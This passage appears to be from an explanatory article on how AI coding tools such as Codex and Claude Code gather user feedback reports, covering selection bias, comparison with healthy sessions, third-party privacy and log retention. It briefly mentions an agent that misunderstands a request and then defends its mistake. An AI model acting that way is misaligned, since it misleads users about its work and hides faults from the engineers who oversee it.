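Reports that users choose to submit give engineers more detail than any other signal, and they are often the only text available. Few users send them, and those who do are unusually motivated, so the reports are subject to selection bias. Coding tools may also run with nobody watching. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ observed that people notice a drop in quality when they work with the agent directly, while an automated process can carry a mistake through three more tasks before it surfaces, and by then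 there may be no obvious session to report.

The number of reports also depends on how a company asks for them. When OpenAI rebuilt its reporting command, it also began suggesting the command in the messages that appear when a user interrupts Codex or a turn fails, and it wanted to publicise the command more widely. Reports would likely have risen that autumn even if Codex had been improving, and those about interrupted sessions would probably have risen most.

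Engineers also lack healthy sessions to compare with the bad ones. Suppose 40 of 100 reported sessions had gone through compaction at least twice. If 40% of all sessions had too, the reports would give no evidence that compaction was to blame. If only 20% had, the odds of repeated compaction would be about 2.7 times as high in the reported sessions as in all sessions ((40/60) ÷ (20/80)). Even then, the difference might arise because long, difficult sessions both need more compaction and annoy more people.

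The company can supply the missing comparison for this question because it can count compactions in every session without reading any text. This is harder for problems that only a reader would notice, such as an agent that misunderstands a request and then defends its mistake. Codex's "good result" category helps a little, but OpenAI's description of it includes results "worth celebrating", which doesn't describe an ordinary successful session. Anthropic's follow-up question is more promising because it can reach people who had no complaint. Users still choose whether to agree, and those with sensitive code are more likely to refuse.

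The user's consent does not cover other people whose information is in the session. A contractor who reports a bug may upload a client's source code, a colleague's name or a file of customer records that the agent opened. When users share a session through the survey, Anthropic removes API keys and other credentials for outside services if they match known patterns, but uploads source code and file contents unchanged. The `/feedback` command can also create a public GitHub issue if the user wants one.

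Employers can disable the command, but this makes problems they run into harder to diagnose. Companies can also let users inspect the material before sending it. An earlier version of Codex's command showed where the log file was stored so that people could review it before agreeing. Few are likely to read it closely, since 4 megabytes of text is roughly 700,000 words.

Keeping the material for less time would be a better protection. Before the October change, OpenAI told Codex users that it kept uploaded logs for 90 days, whereas Anthropic keeps `/feedback` transcripts for five years. An engineer who understands a fault can usually reproduce it with invented code and save that as a permanent test. The company then no longer needs the customer's code and could delete it within weeks.
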